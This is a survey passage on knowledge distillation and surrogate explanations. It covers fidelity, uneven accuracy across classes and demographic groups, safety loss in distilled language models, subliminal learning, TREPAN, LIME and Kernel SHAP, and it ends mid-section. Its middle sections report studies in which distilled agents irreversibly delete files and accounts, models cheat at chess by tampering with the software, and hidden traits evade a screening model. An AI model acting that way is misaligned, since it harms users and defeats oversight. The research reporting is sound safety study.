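In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested researchers' long-held assumption that a student nearly as accurate as its teacher has learned to behave like it. They measured accuracy separately from fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. In their main experiments, they trained students only on the teacher's probabilities, so that true labels couldn't make the students' predictions differ from the teacher's.

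Distillation worked as expected on an easy task. A small network that read handwritten digits was distilled into another of the same design, and the two agreed over 99% of the time once there was enough transfer data.

The results on CIFAR-100 were much worse. The teacher was an ensemble of five networks, and the student was a single network of the same type. The researchers tried many ways of enlarging the transfer data, such as rotating photos, changing their colours and generating artificial ones. Blending pairs of photos worked best, giving about 86% agreement with the teacher on test images at temperature 4. Ordinary flips and crops reached 84.5% at the same temperature. Students of unrelated teachers often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, so a large part of the 86% probably came from both models being right.

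Agreement was also low when a single network was distilled into an identical one, and larger students barely helped, so the student's size seems to explain little of the disagreement. Having too few examples, or the wrong ones, also seems to explain little of it, since more and fresher transfer data helped only slightly.

The researchers then checked whether the student matched the teacher even on the student's own training data. They used a smaller network and gave the student the teacher's exact architecture, so the teacher's own weights would have produced a perfect match. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training examples. After 5,000 passes, ten times as many as in even a long ordinary run, it agreed on 83.3%.

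Low agreement was fixed by starting the student's training close enough to the teacher's final weights. Training normally begins from random weights. When it began from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final ones, agreement stayed low if the teacher's share was 25% or less, but reached nearly 100% at 37.5%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference.

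They concluded that the main obstacle is optimisation, the search for good weights, more than the student's capacity or the transfer data. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can settle on weights that aren't the best available. It reached the right weights reliably only when it started close to them. More transfer data helps the student agree with the teacher on new cases but makes the search harder.

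Starting a student near its teacher's weights can improve fidelity, but most students used in practice can't start there because they are smaller networks with a different set of weights. A team should therefore expect imperfect fidelity even when it has done everything well, and should measure how closely the student matches the teacher.

Some students with the same architecture as their teacher were more accurate than it because they failed to copy it. When the teacher was an ensemble and much more accurate than the student, higher fidelity usually improved the student's accuracy. The most faithful student of an ensemble was consistently the best calibrated. That is a good reason to prefer it to a slightly more accurate student in high-stakes use, where someone has to decide when to trust an output.

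### Later studies of fidelity

Lanzillotta and colleagues partly revise this account. Across training sets of different sizes, they found that the students that gained most from distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher. Agreement never reached 100%, but the benefit seemed to come largely from copying. The two results are compatible because Stanton and colleagues mostly compared students with plenty of data, where the remaining differences in accuracy are small and can have other causes.

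*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies particle physics models that identify sprays of particles, comparing distilled students with identical networks trained without a teacher. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, cutting the KL divergence by more than half on average. Students also picked up some of the teacher's mistakes, including on cases where they would have done better without a teacher, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

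For language models, the link between fidelity and accuracy looks weaker. Ramesh and colleagues distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation improved the smallest model's maths results by about 10% and the largest's by only 0.2%. On four of the six maths sets, students' accuracy was not significantly related to how often they gave the teacher's answer. On the other two, students that agreed more with the teacher did worse.

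They also compared the students' written reasoning with the teacher's, using a score based on shared words and phrases. Students with higher scores were no more likely to do well. The score is crude, since two people can make the same argument in different words, but a second measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking. A doctor who reads a distilled model's reasoning therefore shouldn't assume that the teacher would have reasoned the same way, even when the answer is right.

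Fidelity is also harder to define for text. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that most studies measure agreement on the next token, and instead measures agreement on complete responses. Even a student with a 99% chance of matching the teacher on each token, independently of the others, would reproduce a 200-token answer exactly only about 13% of the time. Most of the differences would be harmless, but a single-token difference could also change a dose or remove a "not".

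A distilled model that agrees with the large model's answers may still differ from it in other ways. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) makes this point about safety, truthfulness and other behaviour that ordinary performance scores don't measure.

### Uneven losses across classes and groups

A student that is two percentage points less accurate than its teacher could be slightly worse at everything or much worse at a few things. Early evidence that compression has uneven effects came from methods other than distillation. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studied pruning, which removes weights from a network, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely. The study used ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

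Pruning away 90% of the weights cut overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but for 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Fewer classes lost ground relative to the average than gained it, but the losses were larger. For the most aggressive form of quantisation, the number of classes with a significant difference was 119. A test at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression affected all classes equally. The count for pruning is far above that, and the count for quantisation is moderately above it.

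Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found in *Teacher's pet* that distillation can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes or groups. They compared each distilled student with the same network trained on labels. In one ImageNet experiment, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. When the task was to predict from census records whether someone had a high income, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

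On the ordinary version of CIFAR-100, distillation helped even the worst class. On a version with photos removed so that some classes had far fewer than others, it lowered the worst class's score by 1.5 points. The harm came from classes on which the teacher was wrong but confident. The student learned both the mistakes and the confidence, and sometimes did even worse. Rarity alone didn't explain the harm, because distillation still helped the rarest classes in an easier dataset with only ten classes.

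This suggests trusting the teacher less on classes where it does badly. Lukasik and colleagues gave each class its own weight in the loss, based on how confidently the teacher was right on held-out examples, and ignored the teacher completely for classes it usually got wrong. On the uneven version of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% with labels alone, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with the new weights. Average accuracy also improved. But on an uneven version of ImageNet, the weights did not improve accuracy on the hundred worst classes. The method also needs labelled examples of each rare class to judge the teacher, and a hospital may have only a handful of patients with a rare disease.

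Temperature also affects how evenly a student learns across classes. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared the accuracy of teachers and students on each ImageNet class. After allowing for the student's lower overall accuracy, 314 classes differed significantly at temperature 2. Only 86 did at temperature 10, not far above the 50 or so expected by chance. The student's overall accuracy also rose, from 68.9% to 70.8%, compared with the teacher's 76.1%. The benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities become nearly equal and carry little information.

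They then measured fairness by the larger of two gaps between groups of people, one in how often the model catches true cases and the other in how often it raises false alarms. In a test of models that flag toxic social media posts, the teacher's gap between posts about different races was 1.1 percentage points. A small model trained only on labels had a gap of 6.4 points, and distillation at temperature 9 cut this to 3.0. Distillation was therefore fairer than training the small model from scratch, but replacing the teacher with that student would have lowered accuracy by two points and nearly tripled the gap.

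## What distilled language models lose or inherit

Besides answering ordinary questions correctly, a language model that advises patients or drafts legal letters should do things like refuse dangerous requests and indicate when it can't answer reliably. A student model can get worse at these things while keeping its task score. It can also pick up unintended habits from its teacher, even through training data that seems unrelated to them.

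### Students that became less safe

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes or self-harm, but the refusals tend to be less reliable in languages with little training data, such as Javanese. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with distillation in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the harmful prompts in a test covering ten languages. They trained three small open models, from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on the teacher's responses to about 28,000 other harmful prompts, and ran the same test on them before and after training.

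| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | After training on simple refusals only | Maths score before | Maths score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The students became less safe instead. Llama's small rise could be chance, but Gemma and Qwen gave similar results when the researchers repeated the training. All three also got worse at school maths. This looks like general forgetting, in which training on one narrow task overwrites other things a model has learned.

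Qwen's rise in unsafe answers also came partly from its improved Swahili. Before the training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were too garbled or irrelevant to count as safe or unsafe, so the model had seemed safe partly because it could barely write the language. After the training, more of its Swahili answers made sense, and more were unsafe.

The teacher's answers also seem to have been poor examples for small students. About a third discussed a sensitive subject carefully, without giving harmful help, instead of simply refusing. When the researchers removed these and trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's safety fell less. A small model that imitates a careful discussion may learn to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. Maths scores still fell about as much as before.

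Safety can also fall when the training data contains nothing harmful. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller ones from the same families, using a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. For the training text, they compared a chat format, which includes the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, with a plain format, which leaves them out. For each smaller model, the table gives the rate of unsafe answers on whichever of four safety tests showed the largest rise.

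| Student | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Trained without a teacher, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in chat format also raised the students' task scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, by 6 to 9 points out of 100. A team that checked only those scores would have concluded that the models had improved. The plain format did far less harm to Gemma and Qwen but raised their task scores by less than 2 points.

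The last column suggests that distillation itself often isn't the cause of the safety loss. Gemma and Qwen lost about as much safety when they trained on the same data without a teacher, and only Llama did clearly worse with one. Many kinds of further training can apparently weaken the refusals that a small model learned earlier. A team should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training, with or without a teacher.

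Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report that a distilled medical model answered 86% of harmful test prompts unsafely. Its teacher did so for 66%, and the student's base model did so for 46% before distillation. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have answered about two-thirds of the prompts unsafely, so a hospital should test the teacher's safety before it considers how distillation might change it.

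### Repairing truthfulness and ethical judgement

A team that discovers a loss after distillation may not be able to start again, because developers often don't release the data they used. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* proposes a way to adjust the finished student instead. It requires a small set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. One asks where fortune cookies originated, and the better answer is San Francisco rather than China. It also requires some general text, which stands in for the missing distillation data. The method then makes one calculated change to the student's weights:

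new weights ≈ old weights − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × gradient

The gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, which is high when the model favours the worse answers. G measures how much each change would alter the model's output on the general text. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the changes that would disturb that output most, so the student should learn the new preferences without losing much else. β sets the step size, and λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable.

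The researchers tested six student models on held-out questions. The models' scores, which compare the odds of the better and worse answers on a logarithmic scale, improved by 5% to 9% for ethical judgement and 2% to 6% for truthfulness. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%.

It is hard to tell from these gains how many fewer false statements the students would make. The largest GPT-2 student's truthfulness score improved from 6.29 to 5.99 (lower is better), but the score is a logarithm of odds, so this 5% improvement doesn't mean 5% fewer errors. The tests also compared prepared answers, whereas a patient would read whatever the model wrote. Three of the students were versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and none had more than 1.2 billion parameters. The results include no scores for the teachers, so they don't show how much truthfulness the students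 had lost in distillation. The method is promising for small corrections, but a hospital couldn't rely on it to make an untruthful student safe.

### Calibration and abstention

A model that refuses every harmful request can still give a wrong dose with complete confidence. High-stakes users therefore also need calibration, so they know how much to trust an answer, and abstention, which means the model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information.

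A distilled model that loses its teacher's tendency to abstain can give many more wrong answers, even if it is almost as accurate on the questions both models answer. Suppose a teacher answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions, gets 95% of them right, and declines the 100 hardest. Its student answers all 1,000, getting 92% of the same 900 right and 40% of the other 100. The student is only 3 percentage points less accurate on the shared questions, but it gives 132 wrong answers in total, compared with the teacher's 45.

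The choice of transfer data could easily cause this. If the team keeps only cases where the teacher answered in full, the student never sees an example of declining. Adding such examples should help, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a small student may not learn the intended lesson from them.

The training method also matters, because on-policy distillation can make a student sound more confident than its teacher. Stanton and colleagues' results on calibration were more encouraging, but they came from image classifiers. The medical results described so far, such as Ye and colleagues' exam scores, measure accuracy or unsafe answers. They don't show a hospital whether a student expresses doubt or declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and exam accuracy wouldn't show a law firm or a bank this either. Each institution would need to count confident errors and declined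 questions on its own cases, for both the teacher and the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The opposite problem is a student that gains something nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues described one form of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher some trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
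2. They have the teacher respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They train a student on those requests and responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for instance by asking for its favourite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than it did before, even though its training data contains only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, the model before any further training. The change that gave the teacher its preference also slightly changed which numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to write those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. A student with different starting weights could learn the same numbers through very different changes to its weights. For this reason,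 *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights.

Some newer evidence fits that account. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at letter counting. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, almost the same as a control student's 9.3%, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on the task directly.

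But a shared base model isn't strictly necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments on small models that differed in controlled ways. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often students became more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain among those students.

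| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

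Even the lowest of these shares is far above chance. Still, choosing a teacher with a different base model would have removed most of the effect here. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need so much training that it damaged the students' general language ability, which a commercial developer would try to avoid.

That protection largely disappeared in on-policy distillation. Sharing a base model with the teacher did not consistently increase transfer, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal is less hidden here because the teacher's probabilities cover every word it could have produced, including animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the loss, transfer fell sharply.

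It is less clear how plain numbers carry the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Students of the Pythia models still gained 40% to 92% as much of the preference as before, but students of the OLMo models gained only 5% to 36%. Earlier experiments on larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order matters more in some models than in others. In either case, someone reading the training data line by line would see nothing wrong.

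Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights, which is fairly strong evidence against that explanation. The LoRA paper also found that the effect often vanishes when the test prompts look different from the training prompts, so a student may pass one test and show the trait in another.

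### How much a student inherits

A preference for bears is harmless, but a weakened habit of refusing is not. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made two teachers less safe by varying amounts, then trained students from the same models on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. They calculated

transfer ratio = rise in the student's failure rate / rise in the teacher's failure rate

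and measured the student's rise against a control student of the unaltered teacher. For Qwen 2.5, the ratio climbed from 0.32 to 0.61 as the teacher got worse, leaving aside the mildest change, which was too small to measure reliably. At 0.61, a rise of 50 percentage points in the teacher's failure rate would raise the student's by about 30. For Llama 2, the ratio stayed near zero until the teacher was badly compromised, then reached 0.25 to 0.32. The test had only 100 prompts, so these are rough figures.

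Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents, models that use software tools to act. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts, had it write plans for tasks that needed no deletion, and discarded any plan that mentioned deletion. They then trained students on the remaining plans and gave the students tasks that allowed either deletion or a reversible action, such as archiving.

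The students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of their attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. The students' scores on three general tests changed by less than 3 points, so those tests didn't reveal the problem. A second language model checked the training plans for signs of deletion, but it removed only one of 1,200, and the transfer of destructive behavior to the students didn't fall.

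The students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion. Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test where the agent only had to name its first action, three students trained in the same way chose a destructive one 9%, 38% and 60% of the time. A developer who tested only the first student could easily have underestimated the problem. When the teacher was a Llama model and the students were Qwen models, two of the three students became more destructive and one became less so.

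Students can also learn more complicated behaviour from a teacher's number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names.

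Both experiments used the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Transferring the French habit through text alone took 50 times as much data, and the effect was weaker. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, but don't estimate how often it happens in commercial products. In all these studies someone deliberately gave the teacher an unusual trait, so the findings are most relevant to a team whose teacher has a known fault or an unknown history.

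Checking a student model for its teacher's known faults may not be enough. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can gain a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. A trait may also come from a model further back than the immediate teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits through chains of models in which each student became the next one's teacher, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. A hospital buying a distilled model should therefore ask which models came before it, and test its behaviour on ambiguous tasks as well as obvious ones.

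### Distilling safety on purpose

If unwanted behaviour can pass from teacher to student, safe behaviour should be able to as well. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its original training data. Its refusals survive later training unusually well, but it is weaker than similar models at general tasks. The researchers used on-policy distillation with safety prompts to transfer its safety to an ordinary model of the same size.

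They then gave the student standard safety training, followed by further training on maths problems. The maths training raised its rate of unsafe answers by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a similar model that had received only the standard safety training beforehand. The student also averaged 48.2% on general tests, far above the teacher's 27.4%, so it gained much of the teacher's safety without its poor general performance. The method also worked for Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a small, cautious teacher can improve a larger and more capable model.

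Training on SafeLM's own text was less effective. That may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' student models got worse, since they learned from fixed text and never had their own unsafe answers corrected. But the two studies used different teachers and tests, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this explanation. On-policy distillation also transferred the preference for bears between unrelated models, so a team that uses it to improve safety should first check what else the teacher might pass on.

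A model can also act as its own teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to extend a model's English refusals to other languages. The student copy of the model receives a harmful request only in another language, such as Javanese. The teacher copy also receives the request in English, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so nobody has to write example answers in Javanese.

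The loss gives more weight to the words that decide whether an answer is a refusal:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

Suppose the teacher's confidence is 0.95 at the start of a refusal, and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a probability of 0.1. The weight is about 0.86. For a routine word later in the sentence, where the teacher's confidence is 0.3 and the student's probability is 0.5, the weight is 0.15. The student therefore learns mostly from the points where the teacher is confident and the student is likely to choose a different word.

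This approach improved safety more than the existing methods the researchers tested, including in languages left out of the training, and largely preserved general ability. It worked whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, so passing on safety doesn't require on-policy distillation. However, the approach can only spread refusals that the model already gives reliably in English.

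The published failure rates for these methods are not a sound basis for comparing them. Qin and colleagues found that the original Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers to 21.7% of prompts, while Zhang and colleagues found 5.7% for the same model on the same collection of prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from Swahili, where Qin and colleagues reported a 95% failure rate and Zhang and colleagues put most answers in a separate category for garbled text. A team choosing between two distilled models should run the same test on both and grade the answers by the same rules.

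## Fitting a simple model to explain a complex one

Unlike a distilled student, an explanatory surrogate has to be small enough for people to read, which limits how much of the target model's behaviour it can reproduce. A global surrogate approximates the target on every input it might receive, though their outputs sometimes differ, while a local surrogate approximates it only on inputs close to one case. For language models, researchers have also tried replacing parts of the network with more readable ones.

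### Surrogate trees

An analyst can fit a surrogate tree to the hospital's risk model by running an ordinary tree-learning algorithm on patient records, with the risk model's outputs in place of the true outcomes. But each question in the tree divides the records, so after four or five questions a branch may hold only a few patients, and the choice of the next question is close to a guess.

TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, was the first full method for fitting surrogate trees. It gets around the shortage by generating new cases and labelling them with the target model:

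1. Label the training records with the network's answers.
2. Find the branch where another question could raise fidelity most. Its score is (share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity there).
3. If the branch has fewer than 1,000 cases, generate more that meet all the conditions leading to it, and label them with the network.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's answers.
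5. Repeat until nearly all the cases in each branch get the same answer, or until the tree has 15 questions.

Suppose 40% of patients reach one branch, where fidelity is 95%, and 10% reach another, where it is 70%. TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying its share of patients by the rate at which the tree disagrees with the original model there. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second branch first.

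A single question in a TREPAN tree can combine conditions, such as whether a patient meets at least two of three criteria (over 60, chest pain, high cholesterol), which helps keep the trees short. On a dataset about which stretches of DNA code for proteins, a tree learned directly from the data had 155 questions and was right 90.3% of the time. TREPAN's tree had 10 questions, was right 91.4% of the time and matched the network's output on 92.4% of cases. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's tree had 36, still far fewer than 155.

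TREPAN generates cases by drawing each value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can produce a 25-year-old with a typical 80-year-old's test results. The tree may then use up questions on patients who don't exist.

Fidelity can also be much lower than the 86% to 96% that Craven and Shavlik found on their four datasets. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest of 200 trees to classify whether US unemployment had fallen, using 134 monthly economic indicators. The forest was right 82% of the time. Surrogate trees with at most 10 questions agreed with it on only 65% to 76% of months, depending on the method.

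Many of the indicators rise and fall together, so a surrogate tree may pick one almost arbitrarily and leave out the rest. A reader could then conclude that the forest does not use the others. Renard and colleagues therefore restricted each question to one group of related indicators, such as those about the labour market. Fidelity stayed about the same, and they judged the trees easier to interpret.

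A later algorithm, *TREPAC*, from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), uses learning theory to calculate how many cases to label and how large the tree should be. It aims to guarantee that, with high probability, the tree's rate of disagreement with the target stays below a chosen limit. Such a guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the labelled cases.

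*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) attaches a fidelity figure to each leaf, the end point of a branch. The figure estimates how often the target gives the same answer as the tree for cases that reach that leaf. This is useful, but it can look reassuring even when the tree misses many important cases. In the earlier hospital example, the tree flagged 700 patients, and the risk model also flagged 600 of them, or 86%. For the 9,300 patients the tree didn't flag, the two models gave the same answer 96% of the time. Neither figure makes it obvious that the tree missed 400 of the 1,000 patients the risk model flagged.

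### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list, like the three-rule one that predicts arrests, can be easier to follow than a tree because the reader stops at the first rule that applies. An analyst can fit a rule list the same way as a tree, by giving a rule-learning algorithm the target model's outputs as labels.

*NN2Rules* (2022) derives rule lists from a neural network's own parameters and measures their fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong. Developers often want an explanation because the model has made a mistake, and overall fidelity can hide a poor result on those cases. If a network is wrong about 10% of patients, a rule list that matches all of its correct answers but only half of its mistakes still has 95% fidelity.

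An additive model, which has one curve for each input, can also serve as a surrogate if the analyst fits the curves to the target's outputs. The curves can show a risk that rises slowly until age 60 and steeply afterwards, whereas a short tree would reduce it to a few steps.

Surrogates that add together one curve per input can't show how inputs act in combination. Suppose the target is f(x) = x₁ × x₂, where both inputs vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of x₁, the outputs average zero across all values of x₂, so the best curve for x₁ is flat, and so is the one for x₂. The surrogate has an R² of 0 even though the target depends entirely on those two inputs. The same problem could arise with a risk model whose output depends on a dangerous combination of two drugs. Adding terms for pairs of inputs helps, but gives the reader more to read.

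### Size, fidelity and coverage

A larger surrogate can usually match the target more closely, but a tree with 500 questions explains very little. To closeness of match and size, Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third property, coverage, the range of inputs the surrogate applies to. In a toy example, a tree with seven leaves matched the target on 92% of inputs across the whole range. Within a suitable smaller region, a tree of that size could match the target at least as well, or a smaller tree could be enough.

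A surrogate that covers only a narrow set of cases also avoids some of the errors of describing everyone with one simple model. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a model fitted to several equally common groups may describe none of them, and that a trend across a whole population can reverse within every group. If a lender's model treats self-employed applicants differently from employees, a single linear surrogate may be wrong about both.

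Readers learn little about other cases from a narrow explanation. This is a problem for an auditor, who needs wide coverage to learn how a lender treats applicants in general, but less so for a rejected applicant, who mostly needs an accurate account of her own case.

### Explaining one decision with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the best-known local method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, set out its steps for explaining the target's output on a case x:

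1. Generate many altered copies of x by randomly changing its values, and run the target on each.
2. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to x.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the target's outputs on the weighted copies.

The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. For a patient with a high risk score, they might show that raising her blood pressure slightly would raise the score and that changing her weight would hardly affect it.

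In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the target f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. A common choice for L is

L = Σ π(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))², with π(x′) = exp(−(distance from x to x′)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies x′. The width σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, and so how local the explanation is.

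### How the width changes the answer

A one-input target shows how much the width matters. Let f(x) = x³, and explain its output at x = 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw the copies evenly from −w to w and weight them equally. The best line passes through the origin, and its slope is

slope = (average of x × x³) / (average of x²) = (w⁴/5) / (w²/3) = 3w²/5

The true slope of x³ at zero is 0.

| Width w | Fitted slope | R² | Typical error (root mean square) |
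| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Suppose x is an applicant's income relative to the average, and f is a credit score. With w = 0.5, income appears to barely matter to her score, but with w = 2 it appears to matter a great deal. The narrow fit is closer to what she needs if she wants to know whether a small raise would help. The wide fit is a fair summary of how scores differ between low and high earners.

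R² is no help in choosing a width, because it is 0.84 for all of them. The typical error shrinks with the width, but so does the variation in the target's output, so a small error is easy to achieve. At most other points on the curve, R² would approach 1 as the width shrank, because a smooth curve looks straight from close up. Zero is an exception because the curve is flat there and bends away on both sides.

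Making the neighbourhood as narrow as possible doesn't always work either. A random forest's output changes in steps, so in a small enough neighbourhood it may not change at all, in which case every coefficient will be zero.

Poyiadzi and colleagues found an even larger effect with a small neural network. The coefficient of one input was positive in the widest neighbourhood but negative in narrower ones, which reversed the explanation. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of widths to see where the coefficients settle. They also refit the surrogate 500 times at each width, with new random copies each time, to see how much of the variation comes from chance. Anyone who presents a local explanation should at least state the width.

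### Kernel SHAP as a weighted linear fit

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of a case. Its copies are different, though. For each one, the algorithm keeps some of the case's real values and replaces the others with values from a background set, such as other patients' records. The linear model's inputs are ones and zeros that record which values are real:

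g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

For a copy that keeps k of the m real values, the weight is

weight = (m − 1) / (C(m, k) × k × (m − k))

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k values out of m. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies with no real values and with all of them. In practice, this fixes φ₀ at the target's average output and makes the coefficients add up to the difference between that average and the output for the case. With these weights, the coefficients equal Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

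Suppose a risk model has two inputs, age and blood pressure, and an average output of 10%. For one patient, it gives 20% with only her real age, 14% with only her real blood pressure, and 40% with both. The simple model's coefficients must add up to 30 points, the difference between 40% and 10%, and the two cases with only one real input have equal weight in the fit. The best fit is 18 points for age and 12 for blood pressure.

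The linear model matches the risk model exactly for the patient herself, but only because the method requires it, so checking her case alone would not reveal its errors on the two copies. On the copy with only her real age, the linear model gives 10 + 18 = 28%, while the risk model gives 20%. It is also 8 points too high on the other copy. Both errors arise because the two inputs together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

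Kernel SHAP's coefficients compare a case with the average case, whereas LIME's describe the effect of changes near the case. For f(x) = x³ with background values spread evenly from −2 to 2, the average output is 0, so at x = 1 Kernel SHAP gives x a contribution of 1. The slope there, which describes the effect of small changes, is 3. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one she has could easily misread it. With many inputs, the software also has to sample the combinations of real and replaced values, because twenty inputs allow more than a million.

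### Local surrogates that can bend

A straight line fits poorly where the target curves sharply, so recent variants of LIME use more flexible models. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses a model made of straight pieces joined at hinges. For x³, this model could be nearly flat around zero and steep on both sides. The paper's method, HF-LIME, also draws most copies near the case, whereas LIME draws them from across the whole range of inputs and then gives distant ones less weight.

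In tests on five datasets with three kinds of target model, HF-LIME's typical error in matching the target's probabilities was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. The table gives the results for a neural network on a dataset of wines, for which LIME's default width is about 2.7. LEMON is an earlier method that uses the same sampling as HF-LIME with an ordinary linear model.

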